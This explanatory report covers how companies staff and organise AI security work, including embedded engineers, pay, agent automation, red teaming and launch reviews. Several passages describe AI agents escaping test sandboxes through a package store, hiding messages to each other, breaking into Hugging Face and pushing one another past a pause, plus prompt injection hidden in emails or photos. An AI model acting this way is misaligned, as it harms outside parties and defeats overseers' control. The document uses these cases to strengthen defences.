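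The firm should consider more ordinary remedies before it reorganises. It could cover the shortage by hiring two more security engineers, automating a sixth of the operations work, or cutting the average review from 3 days to 2.4. These figures assume an average workload, though, and if launches come in bursts, ten requests in one week will overwhelm a team that can otherwise keep up. The 36 spare days in the second row would help absorb such bursts, and a plan that uses every available day is risky because it leaves no room for them.

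### What software firms have found

The best-known figures to compare with the invented firm's 12 security staff come from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a recurring survey of how firms secure the software they write. Assessors interview staff at each firm and record which of more than a hundred security activities it carries out. The tenth edition, published in 2019, covered 122 firms with almost 470,000 developers. About 1,600 people worked in the firms' software security groups, and about 6,300 more, mostly champions, belonged to what BSIMM called the "satellite".

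Across all the firms together, that is about one specialist for every 290 developers. But when BSIMM averaged the firms' individual ratios, it got about one for every 75, because firms with very many developers tend to have fewer specialists per developer. A team can therefore look well or badly staffed depending on which figure it is compared with.

The email firm's ratio of one security employee for every 25 product engineers seems more generous than it is, because much of the firm's operations work would fall outside a software security group as BSIMM counts it. The 96 days left for reviews equal 4.8 full-time people, or about one for every 60 engineers. That is fairly close to the average firm in the survey, but it still isn't enough for 40 launches a month.

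BSIMM has also found that the firms with the highest scores nearly always have champions, while those with the lowest scores usually don't. This is weaker evidence for champions than it seems, because the score counts activities, and building a network of champions is one of them. A firm with plenty of money can also afford both champions and the other activities BSIMM counts. BSIMM does not measure whether firms with champions suffer fewer break-ins.

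Field studies show more about why a structure works or fails, although each covers very few people. *Can Security Become a Routine?* (Poller et al., 2017) follows a software development group after outside consultants had tested its product and run a security workshop. The developers were motivated and fixed faults the consultants had found, but security did not become part of their normal work. Managers planned by feature and left security to the developers as part of general quality, so the plan did not list it separately. A champion would be in much the same position if their four days appeared in a slide presentation but not in the team's plan.

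Specialists who stayed with a team had more effect. For *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security* (2020), Palombo and colleagues placed two doctoral students in a software company as working engineers for a total of a year and a half. They proposed a "co-creation" model, in which security specialists build fixes and tools with developers instead of handing them a list of faults. For *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning in Starting a Security Culture in a Software Company* (2021), Tuladhar and colleagues placed one doctoral student in a development team for eight months, during which the team's security practices improved. The researchers thought this was because engineers saw how security knowledge applied to their product, often with help from colleagues who already cared about security.

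That result favours embedded engineers and champions about equally, since both work on the team's own code. It doesn't show that either works better than a good central team. There was no similar team without a researcher for comparison, and a team may behave better when an observer interested in security joins it.

None of this research shows which structure an AI developer should choose. The firms studied were mostly protecting ordinary code, which a programmer can change the same day. They had no model weights to guard, and no research team whose next training run might be the only way to fix a flaw completely. Ratios of security specialists to programmers are also less informative where AI agents write much of the code, because the amount of code to review no longer depends on how many people a firm employs.

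### Model teams and product teams

AI product development usually divides the people who build the model from the people who build the rest of the product, a division that most of those firms lacked. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about how the two groups work together. Where possible, the researchers interviewed people in different jobs at the same organisation, and they mapped who was responsible for what at each one.

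Researchers found no standard team structure. In one organisation, a single team of eight built a health product for a government client, including the model. Its members formed small groups with different duties and roughly equal influence, and the only data scientist felt somewhat isolated. In another organisation, a small team made a quality-control product for its own factory and hired four data scientists from a different company to build the model. The outside team also ran the model and gave the product team a connection for using it. The relationship between the teams was distant and formal, and the product team had more power in negotiations.

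Both cases suggest problems for embedded security engineers. A lone security engineer in a team of eight may end up as isolated as that data scientist was. A security engineer who sat with the factory's product team could have asked for changes to the product but would have seen little of how the other company trained or ran the model. Similarly, if an AI developer embeds security engineers only in its product teams, they will see little of how it trains and runs its models, and the research and infrastructure teams may need them more.

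Nahar and Lewis identify three points where the groups found it particularly hard to work together: setting requirements, agreeing on training data, and fitting the model into the product. They recommend writing down who is responsible at each point and treating engineering as a key contribution. They also cite earlier research in which data scientists preferred to focus on models but often had to do engineering work too. Security reviews would add to that work, so a champion in a model team may need more persuading than one in a product team.

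The interviews were not about security. Only six of the 28 organisations were large technology companies, because the researchers wanted to hear from the far more numerous firms that had recently taken up machine learning. In several organisations, they could speak to only one person. A company that trains frontier models has far more researchers and far more valuable weights, and it may divide the work in ways that none of these organisations did.

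*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) offers a comparison from another specialism, based on interviews with 26 people whose work involved making AI fairer or more accountable. They most often faced a lack of accountability, badly aligned incentives, and employers who acted only under outside pressure. They hoped to see responsible AI practices in every part of the organisation. But a workshop on the early findings also recommended the ability to veto at different levels. Its participants apparently did not think spreading the work through a company was enough without some power to stop things. Security staff may feel differently, since a stolen password is easier to demonstrate than an unfair model.

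### Microsoft's deputy CISOs

Microsoft is the largest public example of a central team with deputies. In 2024 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a serious intrusion on "a cascade of avoidable Microsoft errors". The company's security chief, Charlie Bell, then announced a plan to put a deputy CISO in each product team, SecurityWeek reported. By that autumn Microsoft had named 13 deputies, according to Cybersecurity Dive, whose areas included the Azure cloud service, Microsoft 365, AI and gaming.

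According to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, the scheme has 14 deputies. Each reports to the CISO, Igor Tsyganskiy, and those who cover a product also report to the head of that product. Mark Russinovich, the deputy for Azure, says that no single person could understand all of Microsoft's products well enough to judge their risks, or have time for detailed conversations with all the engineering leaders. Ann Johnson, then the deputy who dealt with customers, points out that large banks have long had similar officers for each line of business.

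A deputy CISO who reports to both the CISO and a product executive should have two ways to pass bad news up. At Azure, those lines may meet just one level above the CISO. Russinovich, the Azure deputy, told SecurityWeek that his product boss was the executive vice president in charge of cloud and AI. According to Microsoft's 2026 annual report, the CISO reports to the holder of the same post. If both descriptions still apply, both lines lead to the executive whose division sells Azure. A deputy for a product outside that division would have more separate reporting lines.

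Some deputies also run the engineering they oversee. Russinovich is Azure's chief technology officer. Igor Sakhnov, the deputy for identity (the systems that check who is logging in), also leads identity engineering, as Microsoft explains in an introduction to three of the deputies. According to Microsoft's *Yonatan Zunger posts*, the deputy for AI is also the corporate vice president of AI safety and security. A deputy with two jobs can order a repair without asking anyone for engineers, which a central reviewer cannot do, but also has to judge risks that the deputy's own staff may have created.

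Microsoft partly makes up for this by managing its red teams centrally. They still report directly to Tsyganskiy, as do intelligence staff and the teams that write security software, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense*. So the person who accepts a risk in a product does not also manage the people who test it. A much smaller company could copy this part of the arrangement without appointing any deputies.

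The same article describes a new rank of "operating CISO" under Tsyganskiy. Geoff Belknap covers core infrastructure, the company's own applications and the security of firms it buys. Michael Srihari covers company-wide defense operations and compliance. Deputies now also cover areas beyond products. Microsoft's November progress report, *Securing our future* (2025), lists three deputy functions added to the company's Cybersecurity Governance Council: suppliers and other third parties, business functions such as marketing and finance, and compliance with EU cybersecurity law.

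Three more functions do not necessarily mean 17 deputies in 2026, because one person can be responsible for several functions. Russinovich, for example, has also covered core operating systems and the company's engineering systems.

It is much harder to say whether the deputies have made Microsoft more secure. They belong to a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. In Geller's *Accountability, oversight and AI* (2026), company leaders also said they were seeing results. These are Microsoft's own assessments, and the company made many other changes at the same time. At one point the programme used the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs,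 Governance Council to Manage Security Push*. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much of any improvement came from the 14 or so deputies.

### GitLab's changing arrangements

GitLab sells a platform where software developers store, test and release code, and its AI features are called Duo. It relies on outside providers for at least some of its models, so it resembles an AI company's product side more than its research side. It also publishes much of its staff handbook, so outsiders can see how some of its team structures change.

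GitLab used a structure between a central team and embedding. A "stable counterpart" was a named application security engineer for a particular product group, who stayed in the security team and usually covered several groups. GitLab's *Application Security Stable Counterparts* includes accounts from May 2023 by five of these engineers, who worked quite differently. One met his groups every two weeks, heard about new features early, and could sometimes work out before the review began how an attacker might abuse a feature. Another held no regular meetings but followed the groups' chat channels and written discussions. A third said his involvement depended heavily on the product team thinking to contact him, and he would ask around if a group had gone completely quiet.

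The engineers also took turns on urgent duties. During his turns, one of them largely stopped looking for new risks in his product groups and only answered messages. At other times he spent about half of his week on them. The email firm would have the same problem if its embedded engineers had to share the operations work. They would be hardest to reach during an incident.

GitLab later moved away from the idea, at least in its handbook. Hauenstein's *Delete stable counterpart reference from AppSec pages* removed mentions of the named engineers from several pages. Those pages direct staff to request a security review or ask in a shared help channel, as they would with a central team. The edit gives no reason for the change, and the handbook cannot show whether engineers also stopped talking to the specialists they already knew.

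A GitLab job advertisement describes the company's product security teams as "embedded alongside product and engineering counterparts", although they report through the CISO. This could mean that security specialists sit in a product team's planning meetings or that they answer its requests from a queue. Asking how a specialist spends an ordinary week would help show which is the case.

GitLab also tried a more temporary structure. GitLab's *AI Security Working Group* (2025) describes a group the company set up on 12 June 2025, as it prepared to turn its separate AI features into a platform for agents. Of the 11 people listed, seven worked in security and four in engineering. Executives from both departments sponsored the group. Its members shared a set of tasks but kept their own teams and managers.

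The group would finish its work once it had met a list of goals. Members would write down good practice for AI prompts, try out security tools, and provide scripts for testing AI features. They also wanted the release pipeline to advise contributors on each proposed code change and block any change that failed the security standards for AI products. Blocking changes this way would partly replace the human queue with an automatic check, which can run on every change without taking up the specialists' time. A working group like this suits a new kind of product that has no written rules yet. It can also drift, because its members all have other jobs, and GitLab had not set a date for this one to finish.

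A permanent AI Security group appeared in the handbook in August 2026, but it is probably not the working group renamed. GitLab's *AI Security* (2026) calls it a new, standalone team whose mission is to "secure the AI working environment from endpoint to model". That could mean protecting GitLab's own laptops and models or selling such protection to customers. The second seems more likely because the group belongs to a part of product development which, according to GitLab's *Security Factory Stage*, owns the tools that find, explain and help fix security problems in customers' code. Mishaev's *Sec FY27 reorg (1/5)* lists it next to groups that scan code and detect leaked passwords. The group had a technical lead by then, but not yet an engineering manager.

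GitLab uses very similar names for the work of protecting itself. GitLab's *AI Security* is a job description for a director who would report to the CISO and lead a team of AI security specialists. It does not show whether GitLab filled the posts. GitLab also has a Corporate AI Security team, and the labels for sorting requests to that team cover reviews of new AI features before release, risk assessments of models and suppliers, and responses to AI incidents.

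Other departments also share responsibility. GitLab's *Information Security and Artificial Intelligence Management System* makes the product managers for Duo responsible for identifying AI risks and monitoring how the system performs, the legal department for AI governance, and Corporate Security for controlling access. So a GitLab engineer who had built something like the invoice feature would want the Corporate AI Security team to review it. If she went by the name alone, she could easily write to the AI Security group instead, which apparently builds security tools for customers.

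## Staffing the work: roles, skills and pay

Whichever structure a company chooses, it needs people who understand both attackers and AI models, but few people have studied both. The email firm could train its own staff, hire specialists, borrow engineers from product work, or give part of the job to AI agents.

### Five roles

Fazelnia and colleagues use the term "AI/ML security workers" for professionals who monitor how a company trains and deploys its AI, invent attacks on it, measure how serious they are and devise defences. When they wrote in 2022, the US government's standard catalogue of cybersecurity jobs, the NICE framework, had no such role. NIST, which maintains the catalogue, added AI security in 2024 as a "competency area", a body of knowledge that people in several jobs may need. That suits AI companies better than a single job title would, because their security tasks call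 for at least five kinds of people:

| Role | Main tasks | What the person should already know | What the person can learn on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security engineer | Reviews designs, limits what an assistant may do, builds checks that run on each code change | Secure software design | How the model responds to odd inputs |
| Security-minded model researcher | Turns attacks into training examples, tests whether a new model resists them, looks for cheating in training | Training and evaluating models | How attackers adapt |
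| AI red teamer | Attacks the company's products, combining prompts with ordinary break-in methods | Finding a weakness and proving it is real | How the product works inside |
| Infrastructure security engineer | Isolates test environments, controls access to the weights, protects the release pipeline | Networks, cloud systems and permissions | What researchers need in order to work |
| Head of AI security | Sets priorities, settles who owns each task, briefs directors | Enough of all four jobs to question the people who do them | The company's business plans |

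In a small firm, one person may fill two of these roles. Combining the AI security engineer and red teamer roles is awkward, though, because the same person would be attacking designs they had approved.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident that called for nearly all of these skills. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in sandboxes without internet access. The models could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted itself. AI agents found flaws in Artifactory, used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

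An infrastructure security engineer might have asked whether the sandboxes needed a shared service with its own internet connection. A model researcher was better placed to notice a problem with the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Someone who knew both fields could have asked what a persistent agent with hacking skills would do when it could not solve its task.

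The company also had trouble combining what its teams knew. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting online. When Artifactory failed in early July, the security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt it, but the leaders handling the failure did not know that the message board existed or what the agents' messages meant. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages. A head of AI security would have been the natural person to connect the two reports, if both had reached her.

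According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*, the skills that recur in security adverts mentioning AI include Python, AI security, and "prompt and context engineering", which means choosing the text that a model receives. This list is closest to the AI security engineer's job. It covers the security market in general, so it is a poor guide to what an AI developer wants from a model researcher.

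### Teaching each side the other's work

AI engineers already know programming, statistics and system design. Fazelnia and colleagues argue that engineers must also learn "offensive and defensive thinking", the habit of asking, while building a system, how someone could abuse it. This is probably harder to learn than any particular attack. Engineers normally test whether a product works for people who want it to work, and they move on when a test passes. Attackers who fail try something else, which is why the Gemini researchers wrote new attacks after the old ones had mostly stopped working.

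For security staff, the difficulty is more likely to be statistical. An ordinary software flaw usually behaves the same way each time, so a tester who repeats an attack and sees it fail can be fairly sure that the repair worked. A model may respond differently each time to the same attack. If the email assistant obeys hidden instructions in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries 20 times has about a 36% chance of seeing no failure. Security engineers have to learn how many attempts they need before they can trust a good result. They also need to know which faults a change in training might fix and how it might damage something else.

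There is little evidence that training closes either gap. Fazelnia and colleagues turned their catalogue into an online guide that leads engineers through 26 attack scenarios and 25 defence scenarios, and report promising results from a limited user study. The guide is based on papers from 2000 to 2021, before prompt injection was named, so an engineer who learned only from it would not learn about the attack that most threatens an email assistant. Courses on AI security need frequent revision for the same reason.

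A Cisco survey of security leaders suggests that conventional security training matters as much as training on AI. SiliconANGLE reports that 49% of the leaders could not find hands-on experience with AI agents in entry-level candidates, while 48% could not find technical depth in cybersecurity and 45% could not find human skills. A firm that gives its AI engineers a week of training on prompt injection therefore still needs its security engineers, who also know about networks, passwords and how to respond to alarms at any hour.

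| Route | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Teach security to AI engineers | Champions and model researchers | They may stop at the attacks they learned in the course |
| Teach machine learning to security staff | AI security engineers and red teamers | They need time with the research team, which has its own deadlines |
| Hire people with both skills | The head of AI security, or the first specialist in a firm that has none | Such people are scarce, and a new hire doesn't know the product |
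| Lend engineers for a period | A large backlog of repairs | The work stops when the engineers go back |

The email firm would do best to train one product engineer and one security engineer together on its own assistant. They can teach each other, and both already know some of the code and the people. The firm should then hire for whatever neither can do, which will probably be the research work.

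### OpenAI's borrowed engineers

OpenAI lent engineers to security on a very large scale in 2026. A single unnamed source told Reuters, in a story published by AsiaOne, that Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August. OpenAI has confirmed the general direction but not the number, writing that month that it had "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment". The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* describes a presentation in which OpenAI staff said many teams were putting other work on hold to improve prevention, detection and incident response.

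OpenAI's undated page *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security "sprint", a short period of concentrated work. More than 250 people from the Security, Applied and Research departments worked on hundreds of systems. The company prioritized the sprint over everything except critical business operations. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI does not say whether the participants included the engineers whom Sottiaux moved.

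Borrowed engineers can be useful almost immediately because they know the code and can change it, while a newly hired security specialist might need weeks to find out which team runs a service. But borrowed engineers are much less useful for work that never ends, such as reviewing launches. The email firm's security team is short of 24 working days a month. Lending it a quarter of the firm's 300 product engineers for a month would provide 1,500 days, equal to more than five years of the shortage. However, the engineers couldn't review next year's launches in advance, and the shortage would return as soon as they left.

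A loan therefore suits a job such as removing a badly designed shared service from every test environment. The company also has to decide before the work starts who will maintain the result. None of the accounts of OpenAI's reassignment gives a return date for the engineers, but in November OpenAI announced a further sprint with Cathedral's researchers, which suggests it did not think one burst of work was enough.

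### What specialists earn

The October 2026 IANS and Artico Search report, which counted heads of AI security, also covers pay at firms with at least $10 billion in revenue. Coker reports that deputy CISOs at these firms earn an average of $350,000 a year. Business information security officers (BISOs), who usually represent the security team within one part of a business, earn $342,000.

Experience accounts for more of the difference in pay within a role than company size or location does. Compared with security staff who have under eight years of experience, those with eight to 15 years earn about $35,000 more, and those with 16 or more earn about $50,000 more. Someone with 20 years of experience therefore costs only about $15,000 more than someone with ten. It is doubtful that the extra years are worth the money for AI security, since most of them came before companies had AI agents to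 protect.

In Coker's article, Steve Martano, a partner at Artico Search, says that AI is creating a premium for leaders who combine technical security, risk and compliance expertise with an understanding of how the business wants to use AI. He gives no figure for the premium. He also advises companies to consider whether they can develop the expertise internally before they go to "an increasingly competitive external market". That advice carries some weight coming from a recruiter, since recruiters earn money when companies hire.

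These are averages for very large firms, most of which are not AI developers. The best-known AI developers may well pay more. OpenAI's offer of $555,000 plus equity for one job is some evidence of this, although the job was in safety and very senior. A firm the size of the email company can't match either level of pay, which is another reason for it to train people.

### Fewer adverts and scarcer skills

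The fall in US cybersecurity job adverts suggests that security specialists should be easy to find. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 postings in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4% from 320,210 in the same months of 2025. *The cyber talent shortage* (Zorz, 2026) calls this a four-year low. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that adverts for leaders such as CISOs and cybersecurity directors fell particularly sharply. But AI roles grew over the same period, according to *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow* (Curry, 2026).

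CyberSN counts job postings, and a company that keeps its staff longer posts fewer of them, so the fall does not mean that a quarter of security jobs have disappeared. Budget pressure probably explains part of the fall. The Wall Street Journal's *Cloudy Outlook for Cyber Jobs as AI Fills Security Gaps* (2026) reported in January that many security chiefs had flat budgets and were moving money from salaries to automated tools.

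The same article includes figures from CompTIA, a trade group, that suggest a possible mismatch between jobs and applicants. US companies posted 9,215 new cybersecurity jobs in November 2025, 24% fewer than in January, but total openings fell by only 8%, to 24,612. Openings seem to have stayed unfilled for longer, perhaps because employers could not find the skills they wanted or because they were in no hurry to hire, but two months of data are not enough to tell which.

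International figures show more directly how a shortage can exist alongside falling demand. The AI Workforce Consortium, which Cisco founded, studied adverts in the G7, a group of seven large economies that includes the United States. In the six months to March 2026, demand grew by 9.5% on the same period a year earlier, as SiliconANGLE reports, and the share of postings that asked for AI skills rose from 14.2% to 28.5%. If both figures describe the same set of adverts, every 100 postings in the earlier period changed as follows:

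| Postings | A year earlier | Six months to March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for AI skills | 14.2 | 31.2 | +120% |
| Not asking for AI skills | 85.8 | 78.3 | −9% |
| Total | 100 | 109.5 | +9.5% |

So even in a growing market, there were fewer jobs for people without AI skills. In CyberSN's count, which covers only the United States and runs six months later, the market shrank to about 74 postings for every 100 earlier ones. If the share asking for AI skills doubled there too, the number asking for them would still have risen from about 14 to 21. An analyst who has spent ten years checking firewall settings could struggle to find work while the email firm had trouble hiring someone to secure its assistant.

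The doubling overstates the demand for AI security, however, because a job that requires AI skills may involve using a model to sort alarms, which is AI for cyber defence. *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) lists three areas of hiring in its title, but only red teaming clearly involves attacking AI systems to make them safer or more secure. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches a company's systems for attacks.

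Employers also make the shortage worse by favouring experienced candidates. In the consortium's data, postings with senior titles grew by 65% and those with junior titles by 5.9%. Many of the nominally junior jobs required senior skills. Each company can reasonably prefer someone who needs no training, but if they all do, there will be too few experienced people to hire in five years.

### Giving security work to AI agents

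AI agents could fill part of the gap. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* predicted that models would "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that AI already assessed almost all the company's security alerts before a person became involved, while people remained responsible for the decisions with the greatest impact.

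The fullest figures come from the sprint, in which OpenAI gradually handed more tasks to agents:

| Task | What the agents did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the team responsible for a weakness | Matched findings to teams, with 90.6% of matches accepted | Handled ambiguous cases |
| Sorting reports | Identified 37% of findings as duplicates | Spot-checked the priorities |
| Confirming that a weakness is real | Reproduced 19.5% of findings in isolated copies of the software, with a false-positive rate of 0.81% after this step | Investigated tests that would not run |
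| Writing repairs | Wrote all the patches, of which OpenAI later withdrew 0.53% | Reviewed changes with large consequences |
| Checking repairs | Tested fixes after release and commented on those they confirmed | Independently verified the released fixes |

OpenAI sells the tools it describes and has not published how it calculated these percentages, which also measure only some kinds of mistake. A low false-positive rate means that the agents rarely called a harmless fault dangerous, but it does not measure how many dangerous faults they missed. When an agent could not reproduce a weakness, the weakness might not exist, or the copy of the software might lack a part that the attack needed. Engineers usually withdraw a fix because it has broken something, so a fix that breaks nothing but leaves the weakness open could stay in place for months.

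Even so, the figures are good enough to change how a security team spends its time. Removing duplicates, finding owners and drafting routine repairs will take much less of it. These tasks fill the email firm's queue, and agents that did a sixth of its operations work would free enough time to cover the shortage of reviews. Agents also help people outside the security team. Brockman asked a publicly available model to examine his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, including settings he says he would not have known how to configure. He thought many of the 13 were probably harmless on their own. A champion in a product team could run the same kind of check before asking a specialist for help.

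People still choose which risks to accept, mainly because someone has to answer for the choice. An agent can write the code that limits an email assistant to paying known suppliers, but the head of product has to decide whether customers will tolerate the restriction, and the CISO has to decide whether the firm may launch without it. Someone also has to build the isolated copies in which agents test their findings. At OpenAI, building these copies became the bottleneck.

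### Who checks the agents

Checking a random sample of an agent's work is a poor way to find rare mistakes. Suppose agents at the email firm close 3,000 alerts a month and wrongly dismiss three real attacks. A security engineer who rereads a random 5% of the closed alerts, or 150 reports, has only about a 14% chance of seeing any of the three. She would learn more by planting known attacks. If she plants 20 a month and the agents miss one in ten, she has an 88% chance of seeing at least one miss. The planted attacks have to resemble real ones, so a red teamer should write them.

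Brockman recommends giving agents authority in small steps. An agent first reviews resolved alerts with read-only access, while a person makes every decision. These alerts are a useful starting point because the security team already knows the right answers. Later the agent comments on proposed code changes, then assesses live alerts, and finally closes a narrow class of false alarms by itself.

A second agent can check the first agent's work, but it may not be independent. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on another company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. A checking agent should therefore see the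 evidence and the proposed change, but no messages from the agent whose work it is checking.

People also have to be available to respond when an automatic check raises an alert. OpenAI monitors agents during training and testing, and the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

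Companies can easily overlook how many people on-call cover requires. If three teams each keep one person on call at all times, and nobody is on call more than one week in four, the company needs at least 12 people. All of them must be able to tell within half an hour whether a model is doing something dangerous or merely odd. The original email firm, with four security engineers and a small research team, could not run such a system without exhausting its staff. It would need to let the software pause an activity automatically and accept that this would sometimes interrupt harmless work.

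Agents also make the shortage of junior posts more serious. Sorting alerts is dull, but it teaches junior staff what normal activity looks like, so they can recognise when something is unusual. If agents take it over, the company has to find another way to teach this. Junior staff could assess the planted attacks themselves and compare their answers with the agents', or sit with a red teamer for a few months.

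### Promotion for a specialist on her own

An embedded security engineer can do excellent work that nobody is able to judge. Her product manager notices the features she delayed but not the thefts she prevented. The CISO, who sets her pay, understands the work but rarely sees it. She may lose a promotion to a colleague in the central team who handled a dramatic incident that everyone saw.

Rating the security engineer by the number of flaws she finds would make matters worse, because it would reward her for letting product engineers make mistakes and reporting them afterwards. Her best contribution may be a question at a planning meeting that stops anyone from building a dangerous feature. A fairer method would be for her to keep a short record of the designs she changed and why, which two experienced security engineers from elsewhere in the company would read twice a year. The product manager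 can comment on whether she was helpful and clear, but should not set the rating.

She also needs contact with other specialists, or her knowledge will narrow to one product. The firm could bring her back to the central team for a day every two weeks and offer her a different product after about two years. Moving her every six months would lose the local knowledge that justified embedding her. At each move, she should work alongside her successor for a few weeks.

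A firm with 12 security staff has very few management posts, so a specialist who wants more pay may have to leave. The firm can avoid this by creating a senior specialist grade that pays as much as a junior management post. In the largest companies, people who prefer to stay close to a product can become BISOs, whose average pay is only about 2% below that of deputy CISOs.

Security champions have a different problem because they stay on the product team's career ladder. If the manager counts only finished features, a champion who spends one day in five on security will look a fifth less productive than an equally capable engineer who works only on features. The manager has to set a goal for the champion's security work at the start of the year and make it count for a fifth of the appraisal.

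## Running shared security work from design to incident

Reserving a day for a champion's security work or placing a security engineer in a product team helps only if these people know what to do at each stage of a project and who takes over from them. A company can have good people in its product, research and security teams and still lose information when work passes between teams.

Suppose a company trains its own model and sells online shops an assistant that answers customers' questions. It now wants the assistant to pay refunds. The records and decisions for this feature might look like this:

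| Step | What staff write down | Who decides | How a failed handover shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | What the assistant can reach, how someone could abuse it, and the answer to each threat | Head of product | Testers find a function that is missing from the list |
| Rules for training and test environments | What each run may connect to, which safeguards are off, and who allowed it | Head of infrastructure | A run has access that nobody remembers approving |
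| Red teaming | Each weakness, with a repeatable attack, an owner and a date | CISO | The same weakness returns in the next version |
| Launch review | The exact version, the remaining risks, and who accepts each one | Head of product, unless the CISO stops the launch | Customers get a different version from the one reviewers saw |
| Monitoring | What each alert means and what the person on call may stop | The person on call | Someone closes an alert because "it's only a test" |
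| Incident response | A running log of facts, decisions and unanswered questions | An incident leader whom the CISO appoints | Staff who saw an earlier warning learn of the incident afterwards |

### Threat modelling at design

Threat modelling means listing what an attacker could gain from a feature, and how, before anyone builds it. For refunds, a product engineer starts by drawing the path the money takes. The customer sends a complaint and perhaps a photo, the assistant reads the order, and the payment system returns the money. At each step, a security engineer asks who controls the incoming information and what the worst outcome would be. A customer could hide instructions in a photo of a broken vase, or a thief could take over someone's account and ask for the money on a new card.

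A researcher then estimates which of these attacks the model will usually resist, and the group uses that estimate to decide where the protection should go. If the model may sometimes follow instructions in a photo, the payment system itself should refuse any refund that exceeds the price of the order or goes to a new card, whatever the assistant requests. The group writes next to each threat whether it will fix it, limit the damage or accept the risk. If the security engineer disagrees with a decision, she writes her objection on the same page, where the launch reviewers will find it months later.

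The page soon goes out of date. Suppose an engineer later lets the assistant change delivery addresses. The change seems unrelated to refunds, but it lets a thief have the replacement for a "broken" vase sent to himself. OpenAI writes in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident that security gaps often come from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from someone who changes a system without knowing that it matters for security. The company can reduce this risk by linking the page to the code that lists the assistant's functions, so adding a function automatically reopens the page.

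### Rules for training and test environments

Researchers teach the model about refunds by having it handle thousands of invented complaints in a sandbox with an imitation shop. They know what the training run needs, such as software packages or a few web pages. Security engineers know what else the run could reach through those things. For example, a run with no internet connection could still reach a shared service that has one. Product engineers supply realistic orders and make sure no real customer records or working payment keys come with them.

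What a test model can do is a better guide to how strict its rules should be than whether customers will use it. In August 2026, OpenAI was requiring its strictest safeguards for all research work that involved cybersecurity or its Astra models, which it thought might have critical hacking ability.

Researchers should also record which safeguards they have switched off. A test of a model's hacking ability has to run without the filters that normally block hacking, so the sandbox needs to be strong enough to make up for them. Someone should also check that the model can complete each task with the tools it has. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent spent a long time looking for ways around the restriction. A researcher would probably treat a broken task like this as a fault in the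 data and correct it without telling the security team, but that team needs to know how the agent reacted.

### Red teaming and repair

Google calls its testing work "security assurance", which means checking that security controls do what their designers intended. Grzelak, Olive and Pande (2025), in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, compare it to quality assurance in a factory, where inspectors examine both the finished goods and the process that made them. They describe four functions that work together to get problems fixed:

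- Threat intelligence follows what attackers are doing elsewhere.
- Red teaming attacks the company's own systems.
- Vulnerability management keeps track of known weaknesses.
- Detection and response notices attacks and deals with them.

At the company with the refund assistant, the work could start when threat intelligence staff hear that fraudsters have been hiding text in photos to trick another firm's assistant. The red team builds its own version of the attack and obtains a refund for an order that never existed. Vulnerability management staff open a record and find that two more of the company's products read customers' photos. Detection staff check whether the false refund set off an alarm. If it didn't, the company has to fix its detection as well as the assistant, and it would have missed the detection problem if the red team had reported only that its attack worked. Product engineers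 or researchers then make the repairs, and the red team attacks again.

Researchers have to tell the red team when the next round of training will stop taking new examples, so that product engineers can prepare a temporary limit for any attack reported after that. Product engineers provide a working copy of the assistant and a current list of its functions.

Grzelak and colleagues call assurance "two-party review in action", because it checks other people's work and continues after they finish building. A small company can follow the same principle with two people if neither confirms their own fixes. The three describe their own employer's programme, so their paper is more useful as a guide to dividing the work than as evidence that the division prevents break-ins.

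The company also has to decide when to test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models, lists commitments to test at set times, such as during training, before deployment and after it. These policies cover safety, but the same schedule suits security testing. OpenAI's technical report recommends continuous testing, in which AI agents attack a company's own systems to confirm that the most important protections still hold after each change.

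### Launch review

If the earlier steps have gone well, the launch review is short. Reviewers compare the version about to ship with the threat page and the list of open weaknesses. Product engineers bring that version and a plan for switching refunds off quickly. Researchers bring test results for the same model, and security staff bring the open weaknesses with a recommendation on each. Whoever accepts a remaining risk signs for it, and the acceptance has an expiry date because a risk accepted for a few weeks can otherwise easily remain for years.

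The most damaging mistake here is changing the model after security testing without telling the reviewers. For example, a researcher might switch to a slightly newer model the night before launch because it reads photos better, and nobody mentions it because it seems like a small improvement. The reviewers have then tested a model that no customer will use. Recording an identifier for the exact model tested and having the release pipeline reject any other would prevent this.

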